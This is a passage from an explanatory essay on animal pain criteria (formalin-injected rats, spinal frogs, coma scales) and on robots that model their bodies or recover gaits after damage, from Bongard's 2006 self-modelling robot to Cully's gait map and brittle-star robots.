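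The most awkward result for the criterion comes from rats injected with formalin, the irritant that made Asian shore crabs rub and spare a claw. An ordinary rat favours, lifts and licks the injected paw. Matthies and Franklin (1992) found that decerebrate rats still show the response to formalin. A McGill University thesis, *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test* (1992), reports experiments that cut the nervous system at successive levels, and concludes that the behavioural response is "complete within the brainstem". The spinal cord alone does not produce the full response, because in rats with a severed cord the early flinching is weaker and the later, inflammatory phase disappears.

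If the rats' response is complete, then a mammal can lick and spare an injured paw without a cortex, the brain's outer layer, which most researchers think human pain requires. This would weaken the formalin evidence in crabs more than the frog evidence does, because the rats respond to an injury inside the paw for a long time and in several ways, as the crabs did to an injury inside a claw.

Morphine reduces an intact rat's response to formalin, but Matthies and Franklin found that it did not reduce the response of decerebrate rats. So a rat seems able to tend its paw without the higher brain, but morphine seems to reduce the tending only when the higher brain is intact. This is a reason to give more weight to tending when a painkiller reduces it. It is not a strong reason, because opiates also alter the responses of a nematode worm with fewer than 400 nerve cells.

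All this assumes that decerebrate rats feel nothing. *Decerebrate mammalian preparations* (2005), a review for people who work with laboratory animals, states that such animals are not conscious and feel no pain. But the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without a cortex. If he is right, a decerebrate rat licking its paw may be in pain, and the experiment doesn't show that an animal can tend a wound without feeling it. The people who most doubt that crabs feel pain usually think a cortex is necessary, so for them the rats are good evidence against the criterion, but someone who accepts Merker's argument can reject that evidence.

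### People who can't feel the injury

People are the only species that can report what they feel. Adamo notes that people with a completely severed spinal cord still flex the ankle when an experimenter gives the foot an electric shock, though they feel no pain. Klein mentions that paraplegics also pull their feet away from tickling. These reflexes move the foot away from the stimulus but, unlike those of the frog's spinal cord, don't bring another limb to the spot.

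In the nineteenth century, Pflüger's English ally George Henry Lewes did not accept that this settled the matter. He argued that a person who reports feeling nothing is speaking with the brain, and that the cord below the injury might have feelings it cannot express. The biologist T. H. Huxley admitted that logic could not refute this position but saw no reason to adopt it. Most scientists have sided with Huxley. Klein argues that they did so because explaining behaviour by reflexes proved a productive way to do physiology, not because of any experiment.

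When a patient with severe brain damage cannot speak, doctors use the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised to distinguish a vegetative state, in which the patient is awake but shows no sign of awareness, from a minimally conscious state, in which the signs are slight but definite. For one item, the examiner presses hard on a fingernail or toenail for at least five seconds, twice on each side of the body. A patient in a vegetative state may still pull the limb away. If the patient touches the spot with another limb in at least two of the four trials, the examiner classifies the patient as minimally conscious.

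Vets reason in much the same way. *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups* treats withdrawing a pinched flipper as a reflex that would survive a severed spinal cord, and turning to look at the pinch as a conscious response.

The case for both tests is that withdrawal needs only the spinal cord, while turning or reaching towards the place shows that the signal has reached the brain. But a signal can reach the brain without awareness. A rat has to turn towards its paw to lick it, and decerebrate rats apparently do. The Glasgow Coma Scale, an older scale that emergency staff use, also records whether a patient reaches for a painful spot. Its makers defined people as being in a coma if they don't open their eyes, speak words or obey commands, so a patient can reach for the pain and still be in a coma. In 2018 the neurologist Lionel Naccache argued that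 the signs doctors use to diagnose a minimally conscious state show that the cortex is contributing to behaviour, but don't necessarily show awareness. He proposed calling it a "cortically mediated state".

Patients who recover can't easily resolve this. Someone who remembers nothing of the examination may have felt the pressure and forgotten it.

### Whether people ever tend a wound unconsciously

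The biologist Marian Dawkins objected to the eight criteria because many complex processes go on without sentience. She suggested that animals might be "like us when we are in unconscious mode". Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, reply that they have found no evidence that humans can unconsciously direct flexible, centrally controlled tending at an injury, weigh a risk of injury against a reward, or value painkillers in sophisticated ways. If animals were like unconscious humans, one would not expect them to do things that no unconscious human has ever done.

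This is a good but incomplete answer to Dawkins. The words "centrally controlled" exclude both the spinal frog and the paraplegic's ankle. But Crump and colleagues report an absence of evidence, and few experiments could have produced any. A psychologist can flash a picture too briefly for anyone to notice it, whereas it is much harder to injure volunteers without their noticing and then watch their response for an hour.

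Two findings in people come close to aimed wound care without awareness. In 1983 Paillard, Michel and Stelmach described a woman with brain damage who could not feel touches on one hand. When asked, she could still point to where they had touched it, and she didn't understand how. She was following a request, though, not looking after her hand. People with eczema scratch during sleep, and recordings of their brain activity confirm that they are asleep. The scratching is aimed and involves the brain, and they usually don't know about it in the morning. But they may feel the itch and forget it, and scratching an itch is not quite tending a wound.

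Other critics, among them the philosopher Patrick Butlin, pointed out that the link between the criteria and sentience has been established only in humans, so it may not hold in other animals. Crump and colleagues accept that other animals could have evolved an unconscious way to do any one of the things that humans do only consciously. Adamo gives an example of how few nerve cells this might take. Dogs that have had shocks they couldn't escape are slow to learn to avoid later ones, and psychologists have treated this as a model of depression. A cockroach's leg attached to a single cluster of about 1,000 nerve cells behaves similarly. Unless the cluster can be depressed, the behaviour doesn't require any psychological experience.

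Crump and colleagues answer that an unconscious explanation becomes less likely as the separate signs accumulate. That is reasonable, so the sixth criterion should seldom count for much on its own.

### What the frog can't do

The spinal frog does surprisingly well on most of the framework's tests of flexibility. It uses different movements for different places and will use another leg if it loses the first, and individual frogs adjust different joints. The same stimulus can also produce different responses. In the frog reflex experiments in *A Stochastic Dynamic Operator Framework That Improves the Precision of Analysis*, an electrical stimulus to one heel made the frog either wipe with its other leg or pull the stimulated leg away.

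A spinal frog's persistence is more limited. It may wipe several times in a row, but Sergio and Ostry found that the leg returned to almost exactly the same starting position before each wipe. The frog repeats one movement, whereas a person with a sore elbow might rub it, hold it and then put ice on it. Responses to repeated stimuli also fade, so the researchers who stimulated the heel waited at least two minutes between trials.

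The frog also wipes at the irritant, and there is little to suggest that it is tending to damage. Once the acid is gone, there is nothing left to wipe. The frog is therefore most relevant to experiments that put acid on an animal's skin or shell, as with the prawns' antennae and the shore crabs' mouths. It is much less relevant to the edible crabs that touched the wound where a claw had been torn off, because there was no chemical there to remove.

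The clearest difference is that the frog's response is almost unconnected to the rest of its life. Lewes observed frogs that had kept the medulla but nothing above it. They pushed away whatever irritated them and turned their heads aside if the irritation continued, but they never hopped or crawled away, however long it lasted. Huxley described frogs that had lost only the cerebral hemispheres, the uppermost part of the brain. They could see, but they jumped and swam only when prompted, and would not eat unless someone put meat into their throats. An animal that never looks for food cannot choose between eating and tending a wound.

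A spinal animal cannot make trade-offs of that kind, and wound experiments on invertebrates have mostly not tested for them. They count how often an animal attends to an injury while it has nothing else to do. Crickets have been reported to stop feeding to groom a wound, which is more telling. An experimenter could test this behaviour by varying how hungry the crickets are and how badly they are hurt.

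## Robots that model their own body and revise the model after damage

Pflüger's frog may have switched to its other foot without its spinal cord detecting the loss of the first. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, described a robot that can detect such a loss. It works out its own shape by moving, uses the resulting self-model to find a gait, and revises the model when part of a leg comes off.

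Engineers usually write a robot's model of its body by hand, and the robot uses it to plan movements. When a leg breaks, the model no longer matches the body, and the plans fail. Some robots get round this by trying out new movements without a self-model. Bongard's group objected that this is slow, uses a lot of energy and can be risky because it takes hundreds or thousands of tests on the physical machine, whereas their own self-modeling robot made 16 movements.

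### Working out a body from its tilt

The robot has four legs, eight motorised joints, a sensor in each joint and two sensors that measure the tilt of its body. The joint sensors only confirm that a joint has reached its commanded angle, so all the evidence about the robot's shape comes from the tilt sensors. The program assumes that the body consists of eight limbs in some flat arrangement, but it has no information about how they connect. They could form a chain or branch like a tree.

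The procedure runs as follows.

1. The robot makes a random movement, which is a set of target angles for the motors, and records how its body tilts.
2. The program generates 15 candidate self-models. Each is a small physics simulation of a possible body, and the program adjusts them by a partly random search until they reproduce the recorded tilts as well as they can.
3. The program tries out possible movements on all 15 models and picks the one on which their predictions disagree most.
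4. The robot makes that movement, and the program adds the new reading to its records and goes back to step 2.
5. After 16 rounds, the program takes the most accurate model and searches in simulation for a sequence of movements that carries the simulated body forward. The robot then performs that sequence.

A single run uses about 250,000 simulations, so the method replaces a great deal of physical movement with computing.

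The last step depends on the simulations. The robot's tilt sensors do not measure distance, so its records do not show which movements carry it forward. The physics simulation provides this information, because a simulated body that tilts correctly will also push against the simulated floor and advance. The robot had to discover its own body, but its designers had already supplied the mechanics, and *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots* (2019) notes that the 2006 method "crucially included a simulator".

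### Picking the movement that tells the models apart

Bongard's group state the rule for choosing a movement in words, and variance is one standard way to write it as a formula. Let *s*₁(*a*) be the tilt that model 1 predicts for a movement *a*, and so on up to *s*₁₅(*a*), and let *m*(*a*) be the average of the 15 predictions. The disagreement is then

*D*(*a*) = [(*s*₁(*a*) − *m*(*a*))² + (*s*₂(*a*) − *m*(*a*))² + … + (*s*₁₅(*a*) − *m*(*a*))²] / 15

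For each possible movement, the program adds up how far apart the models' predictions are for the two tilt sensors, then chooses the movement with the largest total. When the predictions are far apart, most of the models must be wrong, and one reading will show which. A movement for which they all predict the same tilt would not help to distinguish between them.

Suppose that only two models remain. In one the right foreleg is intact, and in the other its lower half is missing. The program can choose among three movements, with these invented figures for a single tilt sensor:

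| Movement | Predicted tilt, leg intact | Predicted tilt, lower leg missing | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the left hind leg | 6° | 6° | 0 |
| Swing the right foreleg forward | 4° | 2° | 1 |
| Push the right foreleg down | 10° | 0° | 25 |

The program chooses the push because the two models predict different results. An intact leg would press on the floor and lift that side of the body, tilting it by 10°, while half a leg would not reach the floor, so the body would not tilt. If the sensor then reads 1°, the "intact" model is wrong by 9° and the "missing" model by 1°. Swinging the leg could in principle also distinguish the models, but a sensor error of a degree or two would hide the difference.

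### How well the method worked

Bongard's group tested whether choosing movements helped by comparing their method with two versions that moved at random. One version made all 16 movements before building its models. The other updated its models after each movement but did not use them to choose the next. The group ran each version 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times after the damage, with the same number of movements and about the same amount of computing.

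| | Random movements, models built at the end | Random movements, models updated each time | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error, intact robot | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Average error in the length of the broken leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

With only 30 runs each, the difference between 13 and 8 correct body plans could be due to chance. The differences in average error are much less likely to be due to chance, because they are large compared with the variation between runs. After the damage, the chosen movements also gave far more consistent estimates. Updating the models after each random movement made little difference, so the benefit came from choosing the movements.

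Even the best version got the body plan wrong in 17 of 30 runs. A robot has no blueprint to check its model against, but it can measure how much its candidate models still disagree. Across the 30 runs, this disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.425 with the true error, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bongard's group therefore took the run whose models agreed most and used its best model for everything that followed. The robot could have made this selection itself, but because the correlation is loose, this method will sometimes pick a run whose models agree on the wrong body.

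The group then searched for a forward gait 30 times, from different random starting points, and ran all 30 resulting gaits on the physical robot, along with 30 random sequences of movements. The gaits from the self-model consistently moved the robot forward, and the random sequences did not. The robot did not cover the predicted distances, which the group attributed mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures that make its direction of movement hard to predict.

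### A lost part as a shorter limb

In the damage test, the robot lost the lower part of one leg. The program starts modelling again when sensor readings differ from its predictions or when it receives an outside signal. It begins with its existing model and can no longer rearrange the limbs, only resize them, so a missing lower leg appears in the model as a shrunken limb.

The damaged limb was 9.7 cm long, and the program's estimates were off by about a fifth of that. That was accurate enough to find a new gait in simulation that kept the real robot moving forward. However, Bongard's group compared predicted and actual distances only for the intact robot. For the damaged one, they describe an example of a new gait.

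The robot compensates, in the sense used for animals. Bongard's group opens its paper with the same comparison, to animals that keep going after an injury by moving in new ways, and does not mention animals that tend a wound.

Because the program represents all damage as a change in limb length, it also cannot correctly describe a seized motor or a loose joint. In those cases, the search would return whatever limb lengths came closest to reproducing the tilts.

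### Learning the model from movement

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his laboratory replaced the hand-built simulations with neural networks that learn from recordings of the robot. Columbia Engineering says the self-models have progressed since 2006 from stick figures to a detailed model made from a short video clip.

In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson published work on a robot arm with four joints that learned a model of itself. According to *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), the arm moved at random through about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each, and a network learned to simulate the arm from these recordings. After less than 35 hours of training, the network's predictions matched the physical arm to within about 4 cm. The arm then had to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position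 between steps, and 44% of the time when it had to rely on the model throughout.

The researchers simulated damage by replacing one part of the robot arm with a 3D-printed piece that lengthened the arm and changed the angle of the gripper. The program detected the change and retrained its model of the arm, and the arm went back to picking up objects with little loss of performance. Evarts calls this "detecting and repairing damage in its own body", but the arm kept its deformed part and compensated by using the retrained model.

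Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a network to model the whole surface of a robot arm. Given the joint angles and any point in space, the network estimates the point's distance from the surface, with a sign that shows whether the point is inside or outside the arm. By evaluating many points, a program can draw the whole arm in a pose the arm has never adopted. It can also detect that the elbow is about to hit a shelf, which it could not do with a model that predicts only the gripper's position.

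Five depth cameras, which measure distance as well as taking a picture, recorded the arm in 7,888 random poses, at about eight seconds a pose. The model trained on this data was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. In simulation, the researchers had a planner look for a route past an obstacle to each of 100 targets. It found 95 routes that the model predicted would be safe, and 92 of them were.

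Chen and colleagues also wanted the program to diagnose the damage. It first compares the model's current error with its error on the intact arm, and a large increase means that the body has changed. Next, it searches for the joint angles that would make the modelled arm match the arm in the camera images. If one of these angles stays fixed whatever command the motor receives, the motor is dead. If every angle matches its command but the modelled arm still doesn't match the images, the arm's shape has changed.

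The researchers tested the program by unplugging one motor's data cable, which left its joint stuck at 90°, and separately by fixing a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The program classified both changes correctly. It then needed 50 new observations and about eight minutes of training to update the model to match the altered arm. Unlike the 2006 robot, the program can distinguish a fault in movement from a change in shape. But it considers only those two possibilities, and Chen and colleagues left the case where both happen at once to later work.

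### One camera, and a robot that watches the floor

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary camera, which is easier for a robot to carry than five calibrated depth cameras. They compared the arrangement to a person looking in a mirror.

A single camera captures only a flat outline, so the network has to infer the depth. For each pixel, the program takes 64 points along the line of sight. The network estimates how likely the arm is to occupy each point and whether it would be visible to the camera there. The program multiplies the two estimates at each point and adds up the results to get the pixel's brightness. Training adjusts the network until the predicted outlines match the real ones. The camera never moves, but turning the base of the arm gives the same views as moving a camera around it.

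The researchers used 12,000 images of the four-jointed arm, each 100 pixels square, and kept 2,000 of them for testing. The finished model takes up 333 kilobytes, less than a third the size of Chen's. With it, the arm traced a spiral in the air and steered around obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied.

To imitate damage from an overload, Hu and colleagues swapped one section of the arm for a bent one. The camera's images then differed visibly from the predicted ones. They retrained the model with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and its predictions moved towards the shape of the bent arm. The arm had done the spiral and the obstacle course before the damage, so afterwards they measured only the model's accuracy. A corrected model should let the arm plan properly again, as it did in Kwiatkowski's experiment, but they did not test this.

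The same laboratory returned to legged robots in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022), which describes a walking robot with a camera and 12 motors. Its network takes five successive images and a proposed motor command, and predicts how far the body will move in each of three directions and how much it will turn about each of three axes. At every step, the program runs 100 proposed commands through the network and carries out the best one. Damage shows up as a gap between the predicted motion and the motion the camera records. After the network retrained on images from the damaged robot, the robot could walk again.

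This self-model contains no explicit shape, only the relation between commands and motion. Hu and colleagues first trained it in a physics simulation that contained the outline of the robot's main body and the measured weights of its parts. The designers therefore supplied much of the knowledge about the body, just as designers had supplied the mechanics in 2006, although Hu and colleagues say that the model needs no prior knowledge of the robot's body.

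### Identifying a lost leg while walking

The 2006 robot detected its damage by making unusual movements, which may be risky for a machine that has just broken. Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, avoided random movements for this reason. Their six-legged robot keeps using its normal gait after the damage, and its program uses readings from a single cheap motion sensor on the body.

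A healthy robot of this type stays fairly level. If its sideways or front-to-back tilt varies by more than 5° within half a second, and keeps doing so for two seconds, the program reports damage and must then work out which parts are missing. Each of the six legs has three sections, so the model of the body is a list of 18 digits, with 1 for a section that is present and 0 for one that is missing. A section cannot be present if the one above it is missing, so the program corrects a leg listed as 1, 0, 1 to 1, 0, 0. This leaves four possible states for each leg and 4⁶, or 4,096, possible bodies.

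Simulating every candidate body would take too long, so the program starts with ten. It simulates each one walking for five seconds and adds up the differences between the simulated and recorded tilt and heading. It keeps the half with the smallest totals and replaces the rest with new candidates, made by copying digits from the ones it kept and changing some at random. It repeats this for 20 rounds.

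The program identified the damaged legs correctly in 16 of 18 tests, taking about nine and a half minutes on average. It was right in all 14 tests with two damaged legs, but in only two of the four tests with one damaged leg. The robot walks on alternating sets of three legs, and losing one leg from a set makes the body sway much as losing two does, so the program sometimes also reported damage to a healthy leg.

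The method was also unreliable at estimating how much of a leg was missing. Farghdani and colleagues attribute this partly to their set-up, which locked the "missing" sections out of the way instead of removing them, so the robot still carried their weight. The method also worked on a slope covered with sand and rocks. It produces a corrected model, and the researchers left the search for a new gait to later work.

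### When the camera is at fault

Robots that detect damage by comparing predictions with observations need good observations. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, repeated the single-camera experiment of Hu and colleagues with degraded images. They blurred some, added black and white specks to others, and added random variation to the brightness of the rest. Each change raised the model's error to three to five times its normal level, although the arm was undamaged. Filters suited to each kind of degradation brought the error almost back to normal.

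The original method also worked poorly against complex backgrounds, because it picks out the arm by its colour against a plain backdrop. In front of leaves, pigeons or a cluttered laboratory, the overlap between the outline it found and the real one was 15% to 25%. Rezvani's group raised the overlap to about 70% by using a network trained to recognise the robot.

These results matter for damage detection because Chen's program treats a rise in the model's error as the sign that the body has changed. A dirty lens could therefore trigger the same damage signal as a bent arm. Rezvani and colleagues report no test on a damaged robot, so it isn't clear how well their filters would prevent such false alarms.

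*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after they go into use, describes why it is hard for a robot to detect changes in its own body. The measurements that could reveal a change come from the same body that has changed. A worn motor, a drifting sensor or a replacement hand gives no explicit signal and may first show up as poor performance. Without anything like nociceptors, these robots have to infer damage from wrong predictions.

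### Adapting in about a minute

Much of the delay in these systems comes from retraining a network or searching through simulations. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) avoid both by doing most of the work beforehand. They built a soft robot wrist from six plastic lattice tubes that lengthen or shorten when a motor twists them. A camera inside measures the wrist's deformation, and a model uses this to estimate the forces on the wrist. Cutting or melting a tube changes the force that corresponds to a given deformation, so the model's estimates become wrong.

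The researchers listed 54 places where a tube could have a cut or a burn. One network compresses any combination of these into three numbers, and another uses those numbers to estimate forces. The program picks 30 representative states of damage in advance. When real damage occurs, it does a simple calculation to find the weighted mixture of the 30 estimates that best matches some new force readings, without identifying which links have broken.

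For a single tube, the whole process took 37 seconds and reduced the error by 87% on average. For the complete wrist, it took a minute of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. The researchers then mounted the wrist on a robot arm that had to follow a curved surface by touch. Before the damage, the wrist kept contact along 85% of the path. With one tube burnt and another cut, it soon lost contact, but after adapting it averaged 85% again over three trials.

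Adapting this quickly required over six hours of recordings from intact, cut and burnt tubes. It also requires fresh readings from a force sensor or a known weight, so a wrist that broke far from the laboratory would need something of known weight to lift.

Robots with artificial muscles usually have more muscles than they need, so they can sometimes continue a task after one ruptures. *Characteristics, Management, and Utilization of Muscles in Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (2026) describes a program that detects a ruptured muscle from errors in the model's predictions and masks it in the model, so that the robot continues with the remaining muscles. *Diffusion-Based Body Schema Learning Enabling Abnormal-State Adaptation in Musculoskeletal Robots* (2026) describes a way to adapt an already trained model to jammed motors as well as ruptured muscles. Each fault can be expressed as a simple condition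 on the model's variables, because a ruptured muscle has zero tension and a jammed one has a limit on its length.

In *Know Your Body* (2026), a network trained on images and text controls a robot with the help of a partial model of the robot's body. If an observation contradicts part of the model, the program can stop using that part, and it adds a replacement only after checking it.

### What the model contains

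Lipson has called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", but trivial compared with the human kind, according to Columbia Engineering. These models include only the robot's shape and movement, and some include only one of the two. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid robot identifies its own body among others by matching the movements it sees to those of its joints, and then learns a three-dimensional model of itself. The model contains geometry but no physics, and the robot needed physical support when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

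None of these models records whether a change is good or bad for the robot. When Chen's researchers attached a stick that extended the arm's reach, the program went through the same steps as it did for a dead motor. In the work on muscle-driven humanoids, the program revises the model when muscles are added as well as when they are lost. Avtges and colleagues state that their method does not distinguish damage from repair. After they glued cut tubes back together, the stiffness differed from the original by about 9%, and the program had to adapt to the mended tubes as it had to the cut ones. They also found that the force estimates were sometimes better with parts of the lattice broken, because a broken tube behaves more like a simple spring.

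*Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) presents a model that uses a description in words of a simulated vehicle's faults, such as a punctured tyre or a broken axle, to predict how the vehicle will move. The simulator supplies the description. The model could use a description of an icy road in the same way.

Designers set the preferences that a program applies when it uses the model to choose an action. Bongard's robot searched for gaits that moved it forward, so a lost leg mattered only as far as it slowed the robot down. Farghdani's group themselves ruled out random movements to spare their damaged robot, whose model of its body does not represent the risk of further harm.

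The crabs injected with formalin in one claw spared that claw, though they could still walk on it and its length and joints were unchanged. If its movements were also unchanged, none of these kinds of self-model would have been revised, and a program planning with one would have kept using the claw as usual.

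## Robots that recover without modelling their body

Some robots regain a useful gait without revising any model of their body. In these robots, which Avtges and colleagues distinguish from self-modelling robots, the program changes how the robot moves based on the results of its actions, without first working out how the body has changed. The two kinds can look alike to an observer, since each loses a leg, struggles for a while and then walks again. Seeing a robot recover is therefore poor evidence that it represents its damage.

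### A map of gaits made in advance

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that finds a new gait about a minute after losing a leg. Other engineers had built robots that diagnose a fault and then follow a plan prepared for it. Cully and colleagues objected that nobody can foresee every fault. They followed the example of injured animals, which try different ways of moving, "learning which limp minimizes pain".

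A blind search would take the robot far too long. Six numbers control how far and when each leg's motors move, so a gait consists of 36 numbers, each with 21 possible values. Cully and colleagues therefore did most of the search beforehand, in a simulation of the undamaged robot. Their program sorts gaits by how much they use each leg, measured as the fraction of time its foot is on the ground and rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With six legs, this gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible types of gait.

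1. The program generates 400 random gaits, simulates each for five seconds and stores it under its type, along with the distance it covered.
2. It picks a stored gait at random and makes a copy with a few of the 36 numbers changed.
3. It simulates the copy. If the copy's type has no entry yet, or the copy goes further than the stored gait of that type, the program stores the copy.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has simulated 40 million gaits.

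This took two weeks on one 16-core computer and produced gaits for about 13,000 of the types. Because each gait is compared only with others of its type, the finished map includes gaits that an intact robot would have no reason to use, such as the fastest of those that hardly touch the ground with the left middle leg.

The robot does depend on a model of its body, but only on the designers' simulation of the intact body. After the damage, the program revises its predictions of how fast each gait will be, but never the simulation.

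### Choosing which gait to try

A depth camera on the robot's back measures how far it walks. When the robot's performance drops by more than an amount the user can choose, it starts testing gaits from the map. Damage that doesn't slow the robot down would not start the search.

Let *P*(*x*) be the simulated speed of gait *x*. After some tests, the predicted speed of *x* on the damaged robot is

μ(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**r** − **P**)

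Here **r** lists the real speeds of the gaits tested so far, and **P** lists their simulated speeds, so **r** − **P** is how wrong the simulation was about each. The list **k** gives the similarity of *x* to each tested gait, from 1 for identical down towards 0, based on how much they use each leg. The table **K** gives the similarity of the tested gaits to one another, which stops the program from counting two near-identical tests as separate evidence. It also includes a small allowance for measurement error. After a single test, of gait *a*, the formula reduces (ignoring that allowance) to

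μ(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + *k*(*x*, *a*) × [*r*(*a*) − *P*(*a*)]

The program corrects its prediction for each gait by the error it has just found, scaled by that gait's similarity to the one it tested. It then tests the gait with the highest value of μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), where μ(*x*) is the corrected prediction for gait *x*, σ(*x*) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets how much the program favours uncertain gaits. Cully and colleagues used a small κ, 0.05, because they had already explored widely in simulation.

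The search ends when the best speed measured so far is at least 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait in the map, or after 20 tests. Only 2 of the 240 runs on the real six-legged robot reached the 20-test limit.

Suppose the map has only three gaits, with these invented speeds in metres per second. Gaits A and B rely on the left middle leg, which has just broken off, and gait C hardly uses it.

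| Gait | Simulated speed | Similarity to A | Prediction after testing A | Prediction after testing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.215 | 0.21 |

The robot tries A, which has the highest prediction, and reaches only 0.05, which is 0.25 below its prediction. The prediction for B drops by 0.8 × 0.25, to 0.08, while the prediction for C drops by only 0.1 × 0.25, to 0.215. The best measured speed, 0.05, is below 90% of the highest remaining prediction, 0.215, so the robot keeps searching. It tries C and reaches 0.21. No gait now has a higher prediction, so the robot keeps C.

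The robot never tries B, so the program would have missed it if B had worked well, a risk Cully and colleagues acknowledge. When each test changes the predictions more widely, the search ends sooner but is more likely to pass over a good gait. With their setting, one test noticeably changes the predictions for about a tenth of the map.

The program uses only a list of gaits and speeds, and it does not identify which part is broken. When the researchers removed the left middle leg, the gaits whose predicted speeds stayed high were mostly those that used that leg least, so a person looking at the map could have guessed which leg was missing. In simulation, the same search also found good gaits for a damaged robot on gentle slopes.

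### How well the map worked

Cully and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each of six conditions. They compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait, which moves the legs in alternating groups of three. The speeds after the search are medians.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
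| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The search took a median of 8 tests and 66 seconds in the four damaged conditions, and 90% of runs took between 24 and 134 seconds. It took three or four tests and less than half a minute for the undamaged and repaired robots.

After an injury, the robot learns mainly by quickly selecting from the thousands of simulated gaits in the map. In simulated tests with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 m/s after 17 tries. Picking gaits from the map at random reached 0.21 m/s. Searching the 36 numbers directly, without the map, reached 0.04 m/s, no better than the standard gait on the damaged robot.

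The map also limits the method. Cully and colleagues damaged an eight-jointed robot arm in 14 ways and had it reach over a bin to drop a ball. It got within 5 cm of the centre in every run with 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs with the other two, because the postures it needed were not in the map. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) also criticises the method for relying on a map that is tailored to one robot and may not cover every situation.

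Cully's robot, like Bongard's, looks for a gait that moves it forward, whereas the injured animals that inspired the method look for the limp that hurts least. The robot would choose the fastest gait even if that gait put heavy loads on a cracked leg.

### Arms that coordinate through the floor

Cully's robot has a central program that compares gaits for the whole body. Kano, Sato and colleagues (2017) built a robot without one, which they describe in *A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage*. They modelled it on the brittle star, a relative of the starfish that crawls with five flexible arms and sheds some of them to escape predators. The brittle star has no brain, only a ring of nerves with a branch along each arm.

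Kano and colleagues trimmed or cut off arms from ten brittle stars. The animals reorganised their remaining arms and kept moving, and those with one trimmed arm still moved at more than half the speed of those with five. Kano and colleagues then pinned animals to a small stage so that their arms touched nothing. The arms stopped coordinating, then started again as soon as the animals were back on the ground. The researchers inferred that the arms coordinate largely through contact with the ground.

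Each arm of the robot follows the same rule. It makes small random movements and estimates the force of the floor against it from the difference between its joint's actual and commanded angles. If the force helps to move the body in the chosen direction, the arm pushes down and back. If the force hinders that movement, the arm does nothing. Once the arm has swung far enough, it lifts and returns.

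To decide whether a force helps, the program gives each arm *i* a number *a*ᵢ, which is larger the more closely the arm points in the direction of travel. A force *F* on one side of the arm produces a push proportional to

max(*a*ᵢ − *a*ₙ, 0) × *F*

where *a*ₙ is the number for the neighbouring arm on that side. The result is above zero only if that neighbour points further from the direction of travel. An arm at the side of the body therefore responds to force on its rear edge, which drives the body forward, and ignores force on its front edge.

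Two arms can coordinate their pushes without exchanging timing signals. When one pushes, the body turns slightly, which presses the opposite arm against the floor, and that arm then pushes too.

Kano and colleagues tuned the robot by hand while it was intact and did not change the settings afterwards. When they broke the ends off its arms as it walked, it was moving well again within a few seconds. With seven arrangements of arms, its speed and coordination broadly matched those of living brittle stars, although it was much slower when only the arm pointing forwards could push. When a stage kept its arms off the floor, the arms moved at random, as the animals' arms had.

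The robot recovers so fast because it has nothing to search for. Its program does not detect that an arm has gone and keeps applying the same rule, but the remaining arms meet different forces. Pflüger's frog may have changed feet in a similar way, and Kano's robot shows that a change of this general kind is mechanically possible. The robot does less than the frog, however, because a person chose its direction with a joystick and it never aims an arm at anything. *Flexible Coordination of Flexible Limbs* describes a successor with many more joints, which also moved much as real brittle stars do.

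### Walking policies that infer the fault

Much recent work uses a policy, here a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning, in which simulated robots try out movements, a formula scores the results, and high-scoring movements become more likely. If the simulated robots break down during training, the policy can learn to walk with a fault. *Saving the Limping* (2022) describes an early four-legged robot that kept walking with one joint locked, without losing much speed or direction. For safety, the researchers tested only forward walking.

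Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a policy for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. Small robots can often recover with rapid steps, but a heavy one has less power to spare. The fault they studied was a motor that suddenly lost power, leaving its joint to swing freely.

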